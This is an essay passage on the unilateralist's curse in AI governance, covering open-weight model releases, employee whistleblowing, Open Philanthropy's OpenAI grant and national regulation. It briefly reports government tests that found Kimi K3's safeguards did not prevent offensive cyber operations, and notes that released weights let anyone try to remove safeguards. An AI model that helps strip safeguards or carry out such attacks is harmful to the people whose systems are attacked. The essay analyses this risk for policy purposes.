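This rule is sensible for one company but can fail when many follow it. Suppose each developer aims for exactly the level of the most capable open model, but misses by a typical error of two percentage points in either direction. Only releases that overshoot change the level, and each one sets a higher target for everyone else. The level then rises by an average of 0.8 points per release, or about 8 points after ten, without anyone intending it. Developers could avoid this by aiming well below the existing level.

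The group able to act is also harder to list than it was in 2019. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* mentions four other Chinese developers of very large models: Z.ai, MiniMax, Meituan and DeepSeek. American companies could publish even more dangerous models. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps in a simulated attack that government agencies used as a test, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. But the American companies sell access to their models, so their keeping the weights secret is weak evidence that publication would do harm.

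| Group | GPT-2 in 2019 | Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Able to publish something similar | OpenAI, more than five other groups and a few students | Moonshot, several Chinese rivals and the leading American companies |
| Good judges of the risk | Researchers on disinformation, extremism and detection | Government testers, security researchers and the people who maintain vulnerable software |
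| Affected | People who read text online | Nearly everyone who depends on computers |
| Bound to hold back | OpenAI's staff and the partners who signed its sharing agreement | Moonshot's staff, until the company decided to publish |

Forkast reports that British and American government testers, who are among the good judges, published a preliminary assessment of the previous model, Kimi K3, on 23 July 2026. The assessment found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from carrying out offensive cyber operations. Moonshot published the weights four days later, which left little time to discuss the findings, and the agencies had no power to stop a Chinese company. Their assessment may still have had some influence, since Moonshot cut the hacking material from its next model.

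In 2019 OpenAI could talk to most of the people who had replicated GPT-2, and the non-profit Partnership on AI helped host a dinner about publication norms. Developers in 2026 have no comparable forum. The White House has accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and a White House official has alleged that Moonshot secretly trained a model on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Moonshot might therefore see an American company's request to delay a release as an attempt to hold back a competitor.

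A developer in this position can still follow the advice for people who can't communicate and estimate what the others would approve, but its estimate will probably be poor. The other developers might also approve of a release because it would help their business, so the opinion of people who maintain old hospital software, for example, could be more useful. Moonshot argues that open models help such people find and fix flaws. That may be true of some organisations, but others take months to install a fix, and attackers can use the same model in the meantime.

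Publication also enlarges the group that can take later steps. Before the release, only Moonshot could remove the model's safeguards. Now anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can try, and Moonshot can't recall the weights. The developer therefore has to judge what the most reckless of thousands of capable users will do with the model, as well as how it will use the model itself.

### Disclosure by an employee

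Only people with access to an AI company can disclose what happens inside it, and almost everyone affected is outside. Daniel Ellsberg was in a similar position, but AI companies have often controlled disclosure through contracts rather than secrecy laws.

OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported on this, OpenAI released most former staff from the agreements and told them they would keep their shares.

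In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Kokotajlo among them, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to set up anonymous channels for raising concerns with their boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after those channels failed.

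The agreements affected what an employee could learn from other people's silence. Suppose an employee is 75% sure that disclosure would do good, and twenty equally reliable colleagues know the same facts. If every colleague who thought disclosure would do good would have spoken, the silence of all twenty would make it almost certain that the employee is wrong. But if those colleagues would speak only 5% of the time because they were afraid of losing their shares, the same silence would lower the chance that disclosure would do good only to 64%.

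A company that makes its staff afraid to speak therefore can't fairly treat their silence as evidence that there is nothing to report. If it removed the penalties and still nobody spoke, the silence would be much stronger evidence.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, limits these penalties. It bars developers of the most powerful models from using contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger, and from punishing those who do. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

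The law overrides confidentiality contracts, but only for some people and some kinds of disclosure. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across an alarming test result may have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. A safety researcher who reports a catastrophic danger to the attorney general is not defecting, whatever their contract says. But the law gives no one a new right to take confidential documents to the press, so the contract may still apply if the same researcher gives the company's files to a journalist.

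This distinction makes sense given the curse. An official who receives a mistaken report can investigate and drop it, so one overconfident employee does limited damage. A mistaken publication is much harder to undo, particularly if the document explains how to do something dangerous. It is therefore safe to let many people each decide alone whether to make a protected report. However, officials may lack the expertise to understand a report, or may ignore it, and the law then gives the employee little further help.

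Confidential reporting can also keep employees from seeing whether their colleagues have already reported a problem, in which case they learn little from the lack of any public sign. This matters less than with publication, because a second report of the same problem does little harm and may make the first more credible.

An employee who goes to the press can create a new group of people able to publish the information. Bostrom and colleagues observe that a single news outlet is enough to make information public, so publication becomes more likely as more journalists have access to it. If the employee gives a document to five newspapers and trusts them to judge whether it is too dangerous to print, the outcome depends on the judgement of the most eager of the five editors, so giving it to one careful editor would be safer.

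### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board to help oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) bases the case for the grant mainly on this partnership, and much less on how OpenAI would use the money.

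Seven years after the grant, Sempere (2024) complained in *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism* of a double standard over the unilateralist's curse. In Sempere's view, ordinary members of the movement who wanted to do something risky had to beware of the curse and "build consensus", while Open Philanthropy could give $30 million to an AI developer and call it good judgement.

Eric Neyman replied with an example about mosquitoes. Suppose that you and 999 other thoughtful people each have a button that would make all mosquitoes disappear. The curse applies here, so before pressing your button you should ask how good that outcome is likely to be, given that none of the other 999 has pressed theirs. If only you have a button, the curse doesn't apply. Nobody else has had the chance to press one, so you have no restraint to learn from and can rely on your own best estimate.

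Neyman thought Open Philanthropy was in the second position. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was one of the few billionaires, perhaps the only one, who approached giving as effective altruists do. Someone who wants to start an AI campaign with inflammatory tactics is more like one of the thousand people, because many others could have started it and none did.

The mosquito example is correct, but Neyman counts the two groups differently. For the grant, he counts only funders who had considered it and could afford it, but for the campaign he counts everyone who could have started one, whether or not they had thought of it. If only those who considered the step count, the campaigner may have had few predecessors. If ability is enough, any sufficiently rich person or foundation might have been in Open Philanthropy's position.

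Whether other funders could have taken the same step as Open Philanthropy also depends on what the step was. If it was to give OpenAI money, others could take it and did. Open Philanthropy noted that OpenAI had significant funding from elsewhere, and about a year later OpenAI announced that it was bringing in more funders. Those funders did not decline to give, so their choices are no evidence that giving was a mistake. Their presence suggests that Open Philanthropy's money alone was not decisive.

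If the step was getting a board seat for someone who would argue for safety, the group was probably much smaller. OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about funding safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger arrangement in response. *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* describes Sam Altman's attitude at the time as an invitation to join in, with "no worries if not". This suggests that OpenAI was not offering the seat to anyone who would pay for it. Another donor with $30 million might not have got one, so Neyman seems mostly right about this version of the step.

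A third description makes the group larger again. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, its gain was the endorsement of a respected safety funder. Other organisations and well-known researchers concerned about AI risk could also have endorsed OpenAI. If several had considered it and decided against it, the curse would apply. There seems to be no public record of how many people considered it.

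Even if Open Philanthropy was the only possible donor, this answers only part of Sempere's complaint. A lone agent can't suffer from the curse but can still be wrong, so consulting others is worthwhile even if they couldn't take the step themselves. The number of possible donors also didn't change how much was at stake for the people who would live with whatever OpenAI built.

Open Philanthropy consulted several organisations, including AI laboratories and safety groups, as well as its technical advisers. It disclosed that two of these advisers worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to the sister of one of them. These two were among the people best placed to know what OpenAI was like, and nothing suggests that they were insincere. But people who choose to work somewhere usually think well of it, so their support was weaker evidence than the same support from equally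 informed people with no connection to OpenAI.

No decision by the wider movement bound Open Philanthropy, so the grant was not defection. Most of the risky projects Sempere had in mind were not defection either, for the same reason. If the movement's leaders want others to build consensus because independent opinions improve decisions, they have the same reason to build it themselves.

### Twenty nations and the climate

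In an example by Bostrom and colleagues, twenty nations each have the ability to cool the planet, and nineteen decide against it. The remaining nation expects more benefit than harm and goes ahead, and the planet's average temperature falls by almost one degree.

The twenty nations that could carry out the cooling scheme are the able group, and everyone on Earth is affected. The evidence group should include climate scientists and farmers in countries that could never pay for the scheme. Nobody is bound unless their government has accepted a treaty or some other international rule. A nation may favour cooling partly because its own harvests would improve, and to that extent the disagreement is a conflict of interest, not an example of the curse.

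Deferring to national laws would move the curse to the level of nations, though it could still reduce the danger. Suppose a harmful step has a value of −1, and each of twenty countries has five laboratories that could take it. The table uses the bell-curve model to show the probability that someone takes the step under different rules.

| Who decides | Chance that the harmful step goes ahead |
|---|---|
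| Each of the 100 laboratories, alone | over 99.9% |
| Each country, by a majority of its five laboratories | 47% |
| Each country, if its five laboratories all share the same error | 97% |
| All 100 laboratories, in one vote | almost never |

National laws help a lot if the people in each country judge independently, because each country's judgment is then more reliable than any one laboratory's. They help much less if everyone in a country relies on the same adviser or official report. Even when people judge independently, the chance of harm is still nearly 50%.

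The number of countries also matters. If only two could take the step, and each followed a majority of its five laboratories, the chance would be 6%. An agreement between the two governments could then remove most of the remaining danger. The agreement would do much less if a third country could easily acquire the means, or if a laboratory could move to a country outside the agreement that had them.

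### When institutions already manage the problem

Armstrong doubts that events would go as in the example of the twenty nations. Countries usually negotiate slowly over such matters until all the powerful ones accept the result, at least grudgingly. These negotiations exist to solve other coordination problems, but they also make governments share information and compare their estimates of the benefits, which is much of what they need to do to avoid the curse.

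Armstrong gives a similar example from medicine. A researcher uses a computer to find a molecule that might treat malaria, but the program also flags possible side effects. Many other researchers are screening molecules, so somebody is bound to be too optimistic about one of them. The researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on anyway, because later tests are designed to find such dangers. Someone who held back to avoid the curse would be doing the job of those tests with much less information.

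This reply is persuasive where a later check is reliable and comes before the harm. Armstrong lists three situations in which this is often not the case. One is a tail risk, meaning a small chance of an extremely bad outcome. When critics challenged them, researchers altering flu viruses relied on internal reviews, reviewers with similar priorities and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge. These methods suit ordinary research, but they were not designed for an accident that might start a pandemic.

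Weak regulation is another reason to be careful. Governments in the 1920s had no effective way to control pollution, so nobody was likely to stop the designer of leaded petrol, who should therefore have been more careful. The last reason is new technology, which governments seldom regulate in advance.

Some of this has changed since 2016, when Armstrong placed future AI in all three areas. SB 53 requires large developers in California to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. An Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, which addresses Armstrong's worry about reviewers who share the researchers' priorities. According to AsiaOne, China has proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and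 restricting exports of tools that search for vulnerabilities.

American AI laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. They don't generally require a developer to get approval before publishing a model. These laws give everyone better evidence and may make companies more careful, but a single optimistic developer can still publish a model. In medicine, by contrast, a regulator has to approve a drug before a company can sell it.

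Open-weight models also weaken one of Armstrong's reassurances. He thought small companies needed to worry less about the curse than large ones, because governments could more easily regulate a small company's product away after a mistake. That may be true of a service the company runs on its own computers, but not of weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

The talks between the United States and China are closer to the negotiations Armstrong had in mind. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. Both steps could help them compare their estimates of the risks, even before they agree on any limits. Most developers of the most capable models are in these two countries, so an agreement between them would cover much of the group able to act, though not everyone who has downloaded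 a model.

The United States and China have so far agreed on little that would bind anyone. President Trump said after meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November that they both thought some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but he gave no details. Voice of America reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included it. A laboratory in either country could not tell from these announcements what it was forbidden to do.
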